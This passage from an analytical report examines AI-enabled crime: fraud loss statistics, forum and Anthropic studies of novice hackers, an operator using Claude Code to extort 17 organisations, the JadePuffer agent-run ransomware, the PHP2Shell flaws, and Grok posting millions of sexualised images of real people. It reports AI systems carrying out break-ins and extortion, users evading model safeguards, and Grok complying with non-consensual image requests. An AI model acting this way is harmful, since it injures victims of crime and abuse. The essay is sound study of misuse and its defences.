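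Europol is less clear about AI agents that run a whole fraud. Its chapter on fraud calls them a "developing driver" of crime, but its outlook says cybercriminals have already begun using agents to carry out entire criminal workflows with little or no human involvement. Both statements can be true if the early cases are few or mostly outside fraud. The assessment relies mainly on qualitative intelligence from major investigations in 2025, which is good evidence that a method exists but doesn't reliably show how common it is.

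The international police organisation INTERPOL (2026) states that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional methods, and that agents can plan and execute complete fraud campaigns. In stating the finding, INTERPOL doesn't define "AI-enhanced" or specify whether the profit is per victim, per operation or per dollar spent. The definition matters because every compound in the Gressel interviews would count as AI-enhanced if using AI for translation is enough.

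Comparing groups that use AI with groups that don't could also mislead. Large, well-run syndicates probably adopt new tools first, and they would earn more than small ones even without AI. To measure what AI adds, INTERPOL would need to compare similar groups, or the same group before and after it adopted the tools. Until INTERPOL explains its calculation, the figure is best treated as a sign that it thinks the advantage is large.

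Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion* quotes INTERPOL's report as saying that total losses are hard to estimate, partly because so many victims never report the fraud. The $442 billion figure for 2025 comes from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, an industry-backed group. INTERPOL's fraud-related alerts and requests to police forces rose by 54 percent from 2024 to 2025, but these measure police activity, which can grow faster than crime.

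### What the FBI counts as AI-related

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) has the most precise figures. Its Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that it labelled AI-related, 2.2 percent of all complaints. They involved losses of $893 million, 4.3 percent of the $20.877 billion in reported losses.

Complaints with the AI label also belong to an ordinary category, such as investment fraud. The label depends on what the victim wrote. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* describes the labelled complaints as those that contained references to AI. Victims may mention a cloned voice if they recognised it, but they usually can't tell whether a scammer used ChatGPT to polish every message. The FBI said the count could be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

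SecureWorld's *FBI* calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". Losses from scams that used AI probably are higher, but the figure isn't a strict minimum. Some victims may wrongly blame AI for a scam that a person carried out unaided. If any reference to AI is enough for a loss to be counted, the total could also include fake investments that promised profits from AI trading, even if the scammers didn't use AI themselves.

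Dividing losses by complaints gives a rough idea of how different frauds make their money:

| Category | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,100 |
| Extortion | 89,129 | $122 million | $1,400 |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,100 |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |
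| AI-related, any category | 22,364 | $893 million | $39,900 |
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | $20.88 billion | $20,700 |

AI-related complaints involve nearly twice the average loss, but this is weak support for INTERPOL's claim because it may only reflect the kinds of scam in which victims notice AI. SecureWorld reports that $632 million of the AI-related losses came from investment fraud, which is lucrative with or without AI. Investment fraud makes up 71 percent of AI-related losses, compared with 41 percent of losses overall.

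The average loss per complaint nearly quadrupled between 2020 and 2025. If AI were already drawing in many poorer victims, the average should be falling, other things being equal. In 2020 the center received 791,790 complaints, with losses of $4.2 billion, or about $5,300 each. Inflation explains only a small part of the rise since then. The growth of cryptocurrency investment fraud, which alone cost victims $7.2 billion in 2025, explains much more. Many of the victims are older people with savings. People aged 60 and over reported losses of $7.7 billion in 2025, about 60 percent more than in 2024 according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. That comes to about $38,000 per complaint, compared with $5,000 for people in their twenties.

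Small frauds could be increasing without showing up in these averages, because someone who loses $100 has little reason to file a complaint with the FBI. But the averages do suggest that fraudsters still get most of their money from people who have a lot to lose.

### What still limits fraud

Wariness protects people less when conversations cost scammers little. Herley observes that many potential victims will drop out after checking a search engine or talking to a sensible relative. A human scammer has to decide whether to keep trying with a doubtful target, while an agent can answer the doubts for next to nothing and get back in touch a month later. But if convincing approaches become common, people may trust strangers less, which would lower every scammer's success rate. Heiding and colleagues warn that the large profits they calculated might last only until people and companies adapt.

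Competition sets a similar limit. Herley's basic model has one scammer, but when others pursue the same people, each finds fewer who still have money and haven't learned to be careful. In the example above, a scammer who pays $20 per conversation gives up when fewer than one in 100 people pay. At 20 cents, he can continue until fewer than one in 10,000 do. Competition would still eventually remove the profit, but only after the public had received far more scam messages. An agent therefore loosens this limit for each scammer and makes it easier for new ones to start.

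Cheap conversation also weakens one of the defences Herley proposes, wasting scammers' time with people who pretend to be victims. In the example, 900 decoys would wipe out the $18,000 profit on the implausible email. At 20 cents a conversation, wiping out the profit would take 99,900 decoys. Defenders might reach that number by using language models as decoys, but they would have to pay for their models to talk to the scammers' models.

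Platforms can try to detect the scammer's messages or deny him accounts. Gressel and colleagues tested commercial filters on simulated scams, 250 of each kind. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 98 percent of conversations about fake tax demands. Neither it nor the filters from Google and OpenAI correctly detected any romance-baiting conversation, because the early stages consist of friendly chat. Denying accounts looks more promising, since scammers need phone numbers to register them. Europol describes a Latvian network that rented out 40,000 SIM cards, which its customers used to create more than 49 million online accounts. An agent could operate such accounts, but someone has to buy the cards in bulk and carry them to the machines that hold them, and police can intercept the cards on the way.

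As with other crimes, agents help least with cashing out. Herley notes that even criminals who steal millions of bank passwords need mules, people who let their accounts be used to move the proceeds. The attack fails if the scammer can't move the money irreversibly. An agent might help recruit mules or fill in account applications, and Europol reports that fraudsters already exploit online banks that sign up customers quickly. But an agent can't make a bank accept a false identity or let a suspicious payment through. Cryptocurrency helps more than AI with cashing out, and it was involved in $11.4 billion, or 54 percent, of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025.

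Banks and police can also intervene after a scammer has persuaded the victim. An 85-year-old retired physician who clicked on one of Heiding and Lermen's emails told them about nearly losing money in a real scam shortly before, when the bank declined the transaction. The FBI's Operation Level Up looks for people caught in ongoing cryptocurrency investment scams and warns them. According to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, it has notified more than 8,000 victims since 2024 and reduced losses by more than $500 million. That would be about $60,000 per person, though the FBI has to estimate what they would otherwise have lost. These checks don't require anyone to recognise AI in the conversation, but a bank or an investigator is much less likely to examine a $100 payment than a large one.

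## Computer break-ins by people with little skill

Unlike fraud, which depends on persuading a victim to pay, breaking into a computer mainly requires finding a weakness in it. This once took expertise, but beginners could already buy or copy most of what they needed before AI agents could write code for them. Two large studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how much AI has added. Researchers who read criminals' forums found that novices gained little from it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that the accounts it banned for hacking were becoming riskier, and that technical skill had little to do with how risky they were.

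### How skill became something to buy

In the 1980s a small number of enthusiasts wrote their own tools and used them to break into company and government networks. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes what happened as more people joined. Newcomers in the 1990s started with tools that other people had written, often without understanding how they worked. Established hackers called these newcomers "skids", short for script kiddies. The tools were hard to use, so people began selling help with running them. Sellers then found it more profitable to run the tools themselves and charge for the result.

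Cybercrime can also be bought through crime as a service, the arrangement that lets someone order a shooting without knowing a gunman. Groups now specialise in different steps. One breaks into networks and sells the access, while another rents out a botnet, a network of infected, remotely controlled machines. Some of these businesses run on a few low-paid workers with almost no technical skill, and most cybercrime uses ready-made code, templates and scripts.

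Many computer crimes therefore required little skill even before AI chatbots. This affects how to measure uplift, the ability a tool adds to what an offender could do without it. A beginner with an AI agent can certainly do more than a beginner with no tools, but the relevant comparison is with a beginner who has downloaded a working script. Hughes and colleagues also argue that coding seldom limits the growth of a criminal business. Administration, dealing with customers and cashing out are harder, and offenders must do them while police and technology companies try to interfere.

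### What people say on hacking forums

Hughes and colleagues searched for AI-related terms in a Cambridge Cybercrime Centre database of more than 100 million posts from underground and dark web forums. They kept 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025, and read 3,203 of them closely. They drew 600 of these by random sampling, half of them spread across topics, and used a language model to pick the other 2,603 for their relevance to AI-assisted coding.

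The model's picks alone would have been misleading, because they were mostly long discussions of coding and missed more common uses of AI. This bias makes it easier to find people who code with AI, so the lack of success stories from beginners is more convincing.

In 2023 and 2024, sellers advertised "dark AI" products, supposedly chatbots with their safeguards removed or with extra training in crime. Forum users mostly asked for free access or speculated about the future of hacking. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that anyone had learned to hack from these products or built working tools with them. The self-described developers of one widely publicized product admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

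Ordinary chatbots saved skilled users time on generic programming, mainly by replacing web searches for error messages and snippets of code. But users repeatedly said that someone who didn't already understand code wouldn't know which part had broken or what to ask for. When one user posted a method for disguising malware with an AI model's help, another joked that a security analyst facing work like this could finish the day's job in an hour. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new vulnerability.

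They also found almost no discussion of AI agents running a criminal business before 2026. AI was most useful for producing content in bulk, such as spam websites, e-books, social media bots and messages for romance scams. These schemes already depended on automation because each one earned so little. Some made a few hundred dollars a week, and most still needed a person to edit and supervise the output.

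Part of the explanation is social. Newcomers to these forums want company and a reputation as well as knowledge, and a chatbot can't give them a group to belong to. The Kia method also seems to have spread partly through friends.

Safeguards on the models also made misuse harder. After late 2024, users complained that prompts for getting around them were hard to find and often stopped working within a week. Models that people can download and run themselves don't have this problem, because no company can update them to refuse, but users found them slower and less capable, and they needed more powerful hardware. Hughes and colleagues, who are openly critical of the AI industry, still call the evidence that safeguards work compelling. They suggest that the prices forum sellers charge for sexualised AI images could help measure how well safeguards work. Even a safeguard that can be evaded matters,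 because if evading it takes an evening and downloading a script takes five minutes, most novices will use the script.

### What changed in 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to 10 July 2026, adding 77,395 threads for a total of 175,290. The new threads cover only seven months, so matching threads appeared about four times as fast as before. Some of that increase could come from changes in what the database collected, but closer reading confirms that forum users began adopting Claude for coding in large numbers from January 2026, at about the same time as legitimate software companies.

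Cybercriminals mostly used AI for the ordinary programming that an illegal business needs. Beginners kept complaining that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Other users said they had finished a project with AI but couldn't make money from it. Agents came up more often, but mainly for running bots and doing routine administration. Some would-be criminals also lost money to a growing trade in fake access to Claude.

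Hughes and colleagues conclude that AI coding had become standard practice rather than a way to earn more. If every seller of criminal software can write it faster, competition should push prices down, and users reported falling prices. Many also worried about losing their legitimate programming jobs. Hughes and colleagues think this could push skilled developers into crime, whereas iFood's delivery work seems to have had the opposite effect on young men in São Paulo.

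The evidence for 2026 is thinner than for earlier years. The researchers read 575 threads from the extended data, 548 of them picked by a language model. The original study used random samples to correct for the model's bias, so the extension is a less reliable guide to what typical forum members were doing.

A more basic limitation of open forums is that anyone can join them. Ransomware gangs and other organised groups talk in private, and some of the wider community may have moved to Telegram or Discord. People who have found a profitable method also have good reason to keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that useful methods don't normally stay secret in this community, because somebody starts selling them or writing guides.

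That argument is a good one for malware, which buyers can't easily make themselves, but it is weaker for AI agents, which anyone can get by subscription. When forum users asked for certain AI-powered bots, others told them to use the mainstream companies' agents directly, and no local market developed. A capable agent could therefore be widely used while leaving forum sellers little to sell.

### What people did with banned accounts

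Anthropic's records of what people asked its models to do cover some activity that the forums don't show. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample included only those banned accounts with enough detail to classify using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

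Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up scores for the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact. Risk formulas in security usually multiply such factors, which works for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack that lacks one of them fails. But multiplication would give a score of zero to an inexperienced user who accidentally produces a dangerous program, because that user has no malicious intent. Addition keeps such cases visible to the people who decide what to investigate.

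A high score doesn't mean anyone suffered a break-in, because someone with clear criminal intent and working malware can score highly without a known victim. The scores therefore measure how worried Anthropic should be about an account rather than how much damage its user did.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first half of the year to 56.1 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. There were about 0.50 riskier accounts for every low-risk one in the first half and about 1.28 in the second, an increase by a factor of about 2.5. Better detection could explain the whole increase, with no change in how people used Claude, if Anthropic became about two and a half times as likely to catch and document a riskier account, relative to a low-risk one.

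That would be a large improvement for six months, but a company that was building new detection methods could achieve it. Guru and colleagues point out that the mix of techniques also changed. Users asked for less help with phishing and building tools, and more with things an attacker does after getting into a network. This is only weak evidence for their view that behaviour changed, since catching more of the riskier users would change the mix in the same direction.

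Guru and colleagues found that technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score. Skill was one component of the score, so they removed it before measuring the correlation to avoid correlating it partly with itself. Differences in skill account for about 8 percent of the variation in the other components (0.28 squared is 0.078). Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers no longer need to be skilled to carry out risky operations.

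The way accounts were selected could make this correlation look weaker than it is. The study included only accounts that Anthropic had noticed, banned and had enough detail to classify. A skilled user might be included for fairly modest requests, while an unskilled one might have to attempt something alarming. The study would then miss unskilled people who tried, got nowhere and gave up, which would make skill look less important. Skill is also hard to judge from conversations in which the model does much of the technical work, and errors in measuring it would weaken the correlation further.

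### Whether the two studies conflict

| | Forum study | Account study |
|---|---|---|
| Who appears in it | People who post on open forums | Claude users whom Anthropic caught |
| What it records | What people say about AI | What people asked a model to do |
| Period | November 2022 to July 2026 | March 2025 to March 2026 |
| Who is likely to be missing | Private groups and people who keep quiet | Users of other models, undetected users and many who gave up |
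| Whether it measures successful break-ins | No | No |

The studies largely agree on what most people use AI for. Guru and colleagues found that 69 percent of the accounts used Claude to develop tools or other resources before an attack, which fits forum users' reports of getting help with code. Only 54 of the 832 accounts, or 6.5 percent, used it to move from one machine to another inside a network. These 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, partly because the scoring treats such activity as more dangerous.

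The findings on skill also conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different groups. Hughes and colleagues observe many people who want to become hackers, most of whom get little from AI. Guru and colleagues observe people who got far enough for Anthropic to document what they did. Skill could matter a great deal for getting into the second group but much less for how much its members achieve. Similarly, height helps people become professional basketball players but is much less useful for predicting which professionals score the most points.

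The studies still differ on malware. Guru and colleagues classify 560 accounts as having used Claude to develop malware, while Hughes and colleagues found little sign that models were improving it and no serious malware for sale with AI built in. Both findings can be true if most of the 560 used Claude to make ordinary malware a little faster. But Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a seller of AI-generated ransomware and says that people with few technical skills had used AI to develop such programs. Ransomware locks a victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. If people who couldn't otherwise have written ransomware can now sell it, AI is lowering the skill needed to sell crime as a service, a part of the trade where the forum study found little change.

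The account study also covers only about the first three months after forum users began adopting Claude in large numbers in January 2026. Models have improved a good deal since both studies ended. Neither study tests uplift, which would require following a group of beginners over time to see how many manage a break-in with AI and how many would have managed it with a downloaded script.

### One operator and seventeen organisations

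Individual cases give more detail about what an agent contributed to a crime, but they do not show how common such crimes are. In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that one criminal had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to steal data and threaten to publish it. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including hospitals and other healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

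Anthropic calls the targeting opportunistic. The agent searched the internet for systems with weak protection. Once inside, it analysed the stolen financial records to work out how much each victim could pay, and ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. A human gang could have done the same, but somebody would have had to read all those records.

Anthropic concludes that one person can now have the impact of a whole criminal team. This is evidence about labour more than about skill, because the operator gave the agent written instructions on his preferred methods and so evidently already knew something about breaking into networks. In the inequality pV > s + c + qF, the agent reduced s by finding targets and c by doing the work of several accomplices. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone paid, so the operation may have failed as a business even though it seriously harmed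 privacy. But a single payment at the lowest demand would have brought in $75,000, probably far more than it cost to run the agent.

### An extortion attack that may not have been able to collect

In July 2026 the security company Sysdig reported what it considers the first ransomware attack that an AI agent ran from beginning to end. Clark (2026) describes in *JADEPUFFER* how the agent broke into an internet-facing server, apparently a decoy that Sysdig was watching, and used it to attack another organisation's database server. The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted databases and left a ransom note. When a login failed, it diagnosed and fixed the problem in 31 seconds, which is one reason Clark thinks no human was typing the commands.

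The agent was much less competent at extortion. It created an encryption key, displayed it once and never saved it or sent it anywhere, so the victim couldn't have recovered the records even by paying. The payment address in the ransom note is a standard example in Bitcoin documentation, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data. But the address belongs to a live wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin, and Clark can't rule out that the operator controlled it.

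Clark writes that anyone who can pay to run an agent can now carry out a ransomware attack. That seems right for destroying data but not for getting paid, which this operator may well have lacked the skill to do. A victim who learns that the decryption key is gone has no reason to pay, and any payment might have gone to a stranger. Experienced ransomware gangs have to return the data often enough for victims to believe that paying works.

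*The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) reports a more basic objection from Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel. Walton says that a person still directed the agent and made mistakes that look like an amateur's. He worries that talk of autonomous attacks will draw attention away from the people responsible.

The evidence for full automation is also incomplete. The agent logged in to the database server with a valid administrator password, but Sysdig never saw where it got the password. If the operator stole or bought it beforehand, a person supplied one of the most important parts of the attack. Sysdig also couldn't see the operator's instructions, so we don't know who chose the victim or why.

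But the case supports the hypothesis only if the offender was an amateur. Walton's criticism weakens the claim that AI acted alone, but it strengthens the claim that AI let someone with little skill do serious damage. The lack of profit would discourage a rational criminal from trying again, but not someone who enjoys causing damage, and it doesn't help the victim.

News coverage made the operation sound more complete than the evidence supports. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* lists negotiation with the victim among the tasks the hacker automated, but Clark's first-hand account describes only the note. Clark also found no evidence that the agent had copied the databases before deleting them, despite a comment in its code to the contrary. Axios mentions another lone hacker who used AI to do weeks of work in 72 hours, and quotes researchers who still see basic mistakes in many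 AI-assisted attacks.

AI also helped the attacker by making the target easier to break into. The agent got in through a server running software for building AI applications, which organisations often set up quickly and without proper protection. Ben Collier, one of the forum researchers, told the University of Edinburgh in May 2026 that the immediate danger comes from companies and the public adopting poorly secured AI systems, which criminals could attack with little effort or skill. The skill a crime requires can fall because targets become easier, even if offenders' tools stay the same, as happened when Hyundai and Kia sold millions of cars without immobilisers.

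### The PHP flaws of October 2026

JadePuffer's agent relied on weaknesses that had long been public. AI can also help find new ones, and a newly discovered flaw in popular software might give unskilled attackers millions of targets at once. Security experts feared this in October 2026, when researchers disclosed two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites.

Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, explains that in 2024 researchers noticed some of the bugs later used in the PHP2Shell attacks. Nobody could find a way to exploit them, so nobody fixed them. In 2026 a team at the security firm Calif used AI to develop the attacks and warned the foundation that maintains PHP. Developing them took skill even with AI, but once somebody packages an attack as a script, using it takes little skill.

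PHP's maintainers released fixes on 21 October. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the earliest attempted attacks to 17 October and reports mass activity soon after the fixes came out. A fix can help attackers, because comparing the old and new versions reveals the flaw. By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful break-in at that point. Some Japanese banks had nevertheless taken services offline.

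The operators of a botnet joined the attacks the next day, and researchers demonstrated a way around one of the protections that had made the flaws hard to use. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* that there was still no confirmed break-in. A few days later, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that attacks had worked against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers. By the end of the month, Whittaker wrote that the security world had largely averted a wave of mass hacks.

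Millions of attempts show how little effort each one takes, but not how many attackers there were, since one person with a botnet can make a huge number. Searching for targets took almost no effort, because an attacker could send the same request to every website without checking what software each one ran. But easy searching is of little use when the chance of success is close to zero. Attempts on this scale were also easy for companies like Cloudflare to notice, and possibly to block.

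Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. It is hard to tell, because several explanations fit the quiet outcome. The flaws may have been too hard to exploit reliably, or website owners may have patched quickly enough. Some organisations, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, temporarily limited access to their sites, which protected them whether or not the attacks would have worked. The episode isn't entirely over, as Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, describes a related flaw that reopened the same route in November.

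### Skill, ability and scale

In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that skill and ability used to be nearly the same thing, because people could do only what they had learned to do, but that software separated them. A script kiddie has the ability to attack a website without the skill, and AI widens this gap because it can adapt to situations that a script's author never anticipated.

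Schneier worries about this partly because learning a skill also changes people. Many doctors know how to poison somebody, but their years of training also teach them professional ethics. People who get the ability from a machine skip that training. One of his readers suggested that murderous doctors are rare because medical school takes a decade of self-control and teachers can fail students who seem dangerous. If so, training works mainly as a filter. Either way, an AI agent removes a barrier to crime that is separate from computer security.

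Hacking never had much of this protection, since many skilled hackers are criminals. But the forums give beginners a reason to spend months learning, and some presumably lose interest or find legitimate work before they do much damage. Someone who can attack immediately could do that damage before either happens.

Schneier and the forum researchers disagree most clearly about safeguards. Schneier thinks they will fail in the long run because several open models working together are already as good as the leading companies' models, and people will share them as they once shared scripts. Hughes and colleagues found that safeguards were working and that forum users considered open models inferior. Walton told Axios in July 2026 that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open models take expertise and computing power to run. Both positions can be right at different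 times, because safeguards make misuse harder as long as the best unrestricted model is noticeably worse or harder to use, and that gap shrinks as open models improve.

Another of Schneier's readers rejected the whole distinction and argued that the problem is scale. On this view it doesn't matter whether an expert, a script kiddie or an AI took over a machine. What matters is that so many badly protected machines are connected to the internet, and that an attacker can combine them into a weapon. The total number of break-ins is the number of attackers, times the attempts each one makes, times the success rate, so either skill or scale could increase it. With invented numbers:

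| | Attackers | Attempts each | Success rate | Break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 100 | 5% | 500 |
| AI brings in unskilled attackers | 1,000 | 100 | 1% | 1,000 |
| AI multiplies the existing attackers' work | 100 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

Victims are equally badly off in the last two rows, but arrests prevent more break-ins in one case than in the other. If ten arrests stop ten average attackers, they prevent 10 break-ins when AI has brought in beginners and 100 when it has made existing criminals more productive. Safeguards that discourage novices would help much more in the first case, because a determined expert would find a way around them.

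So far, the evidence fits scale somewhat better than skill. Skilled forum users gained the most, the operator who attacked 17 organisations already had his own methods, and the millions of PHP attempts had hardly any confirmed success. JadePuffer is the best case for skill, and it may have earned nothing. But scale and skill aren't entirely separate, because an agent that will try ten thousand times can make up for an unskilled attacker's tiny success rate.

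A third reader argued that the number of script kiddies doesn't matter, because defences that keep one out will keep them all out. That is true if they all run the same script, but an agent can try something else when an attack fails, as JadePuffer's did within seconds, so defences that stop one attacker are now less certain to stop the others. JadePuffer's attack still depended on an old vulnerability and a default security key that the owner had never changed. Schneier notes that when the intelligence agencies of five English-speaking countries warned about AI-driven attacks in 2026, they mostly repeated advice that security professionals had been giving for decades. Many website owners hadn't followed it, and were still running outdated versions of PHP when the October fixes came out.

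## Sexualised images of real people

In early January 2026, a user of the social network X could post a public request for a sexualised picture of a real woman, and Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would often reply with one. Grok posted at least 1.8 million such images in nine days. Getting a picture this way was much easier than attacking a computer with an AI agent, where the attacker may fail to get in, or get in and fail to get paid. It involved no agent, and the user didn't need to turn the result into money.

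### From photo editing to a single request

Making a convincing fake once took time and skill with photo-editing software. Specialist AI models later automated the editing, but users still had to find one and get it running. Then sellers offered the pictures as a service, so a buyer needed no skill and only had to pay and send a stranger the victim's photograph. In the forum study of would-be hackers, Hughes and colleagues found one seller who charged a dollar a picture in 2023.

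*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) divides the older process into four steps: finding a tool, getting a photograph, making the image in private and publishing it somewhere else. Each step took some effort, and the gap between making an image and publishing it gave people a chance to stop. On X, all four became one step. The photograph was often on the platform already, and Grok's reply published the new image in the same thread.

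This brought the search cost, s, and the cost of carrying out the act, c, close to zero in the inequality pV > s + c + qF. V was whatever the user got from looking at the image or humiliating the person in it, and even a passing whim could now be enough to satisfy the inequality. At the forum seller's price, 1.8 million pictures would have cost $1.8 million, and most of the people who asked Grok for one would presumably not have paid.

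Users also made these requests in public, from accounts that police could try to trace, so they evidently didn't expect much punishment. They had some reason not to, since the British government was still promising to bring into force powers to criminalise creating such images, according to *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes as Ofcom probes X*.

### How many images Grok made

xAI introduced Grok's image editing in December 2025. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report for The New York Times that interest exploded on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. The tool was therefore available before the surge, and publicity from the platform's owner probably helped to cause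 it. The Kias were similar, since they had been easy to steal for years before videos drew attention to them.

Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised:

| Who counted | What they examined | What they counted | Estimate | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher | Grok's images over 24 hours | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | 160,000 in one day | 6,700 |
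| The New York Times | 525,000 images from seven days | Sexualised images of women | 1.8 million in nine days | 8,300 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) | Random sample of 20,000 from 11 days | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 3.0 million in 11 days | 11,400 |

Oh's hourly figure comes from Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The CCDH, a British nonprofit, also used AI to help with its count. It classified 12,995 of its 20,000 images (65 percent) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

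The CCDH's sample was so large that chance would move its percentage by less than one point either way. The estimates differ mainly because the groups counted different things. The CCDH counted images of anyone in underwear or swimwear, which would include a picture like Musk's. None of the three could check whether the person in an image had agreed to it. But the increase doesn't depend on the definition. Even if every image Grok posted in the nine days before 31 December had been sexualised, the Times's estimate for the next nine days would be nearly six times as high.

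The CCDH also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of about 23,000. Because 101 is a small number, sampling error alone means the true total could be between about 19,000 and 28,000.

Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. At the rate the Times reported, Grok posted that many sexualised images of women about every five hours. A video takes more work to make than a still picture. Users also had to seek out the forum, while Grok was available to anyone already on X.

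### Who is depicted

Conger and colleagues found influencers, musicians and actresses among the women in the images, along with people who seemed to be everyday users of X. Fontana and colleagues studied a later period, from 19 February to 27 March 2026, and found that 86 percent of the conversations that produced a sexualised image had a single target. About 81 percent of the targets looked feminine. Content creators, celebrities and private individuals each made up roughly a quarter. These shares are very approximate, because the model that assigned the roles was right only 52 percent of the time when the researchers checked it.

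Whether this is opportunistic targeting depends on the user's motive. Someone who wants to humiliate a classmate, a former partner or a politician chooses the victim because of who she is. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh quotes a post that asked readers whether they had ever wanted to see "your neighbor or a girl you know" without clothes. The post appeals to people with a particular victim in mind. But a user who asks Grok to undress a stranger whose photograph has just appeared on his screen chooses her because she is easy to reach. In both cases, the photograph is usually already online.

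Researchers have tried to measure the prevalence of sexual deepfakes of politicians. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They report that deepfake pornography depicts or is associated with 46 women, about one in six of the female members, and four men. "Associated with" is a broad category, and only eight members, all women (roughly one woman in 35), appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. Another 22 members had their biography or portrait on a page that linked to a tool for making such images. Those pages are evidence that somebody expected demand for the images, but not that anyone had made one.

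Politicians are unusually visible, so neither figure applies to women in general, let alone schoolchildren. The January estimates don't help either, because they count images, and one person can appear in many.

### Effects on victims

Fontana and colleagues cite a 2021 study by McGlynn and others, who interviewed 75 people about image-based sexual abuse. Beyond immediate distress, participants described isolation, a rupture in their social lives and a threat to their whole existence. The interviews covered sexual images in general and took place long before Grok's image editing, so they don't show whether a fake does as much damage as a real photograph. But a realistic fake can still reach a victim's family or employer, and on X it appeared where her followers might see it.

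Getting an image removed can be difficult. On 5 January one woman publicly told Grok to delete a picture of her and said she had never given permission. In an earlier audit that Fontana and colleagues cite, researchers reported non-consensual sexual content to X, and X removed none of it within three weeks. When they reported content as a copyright violation instead, X removed it quickly.

### Whether the restrictions worked

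X restricted Grok in two stages. On 8 January it limited image-making to users who paid for certain premium features, and the number of images fell significantly. On 14 January, a date given in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, it stopped Grok's public account from producing pictures of real people in revealing clothing. The first change is useful evidence about friction, because for six days users mainly faced a higher price. (An audit of 43 incidents, which Fontana and colleagues cite, objected that charging for the feature made money from it without dealing with the risk.)

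Fontana and colleagues collected about two million public Grok conversations from the weeks after both changes. They could analyse 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these, and a person checked each flagged conversation. In 1,526 conversations, or 3.05 percent of the 50,041, the user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. In 57 of those 1,526, the user claimed to be the person in the picture.

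The 3 percent figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 41 and 65 percent, because the studies measured different things. Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request, while the Times and the CCDH judged only the image. This would explain the whole difference from the Times's figure only if about one in 13 of the images the Times counted met the stricter definition. That seems too few, given how many users were asking Grok to remove people's clothes. Deleted images don't explain the difference either. The researchers could no longer retrieve images from another 1,436 conversations, but even if all of those images had been sexualised, the share would still be below 6 percent.

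So the share of images that were sexualised probably did fall a great deal. It is less clear how much the restrictions contributed, because the fad may have been passing anyway, several governments had opened investigations, and there was no similar platform without restrictions to compare X with. The study also capped how much it collected, so it can estimate the share of sexualised images but not the total number.

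The remaining activity was concentrated among a few users. The 1,526 cases came from 839 accounts, and a fifth of the cases came from the nine most active accounts. That is about 34 cases each in 37 days, and the real numbers were probably higher because the researchers saw only a sample. We would expect this pattern if friction put off casual users more than determined ones. Suspending those nine accounts could have prevented a fifth of the cases, at least until their owners opened new ones.

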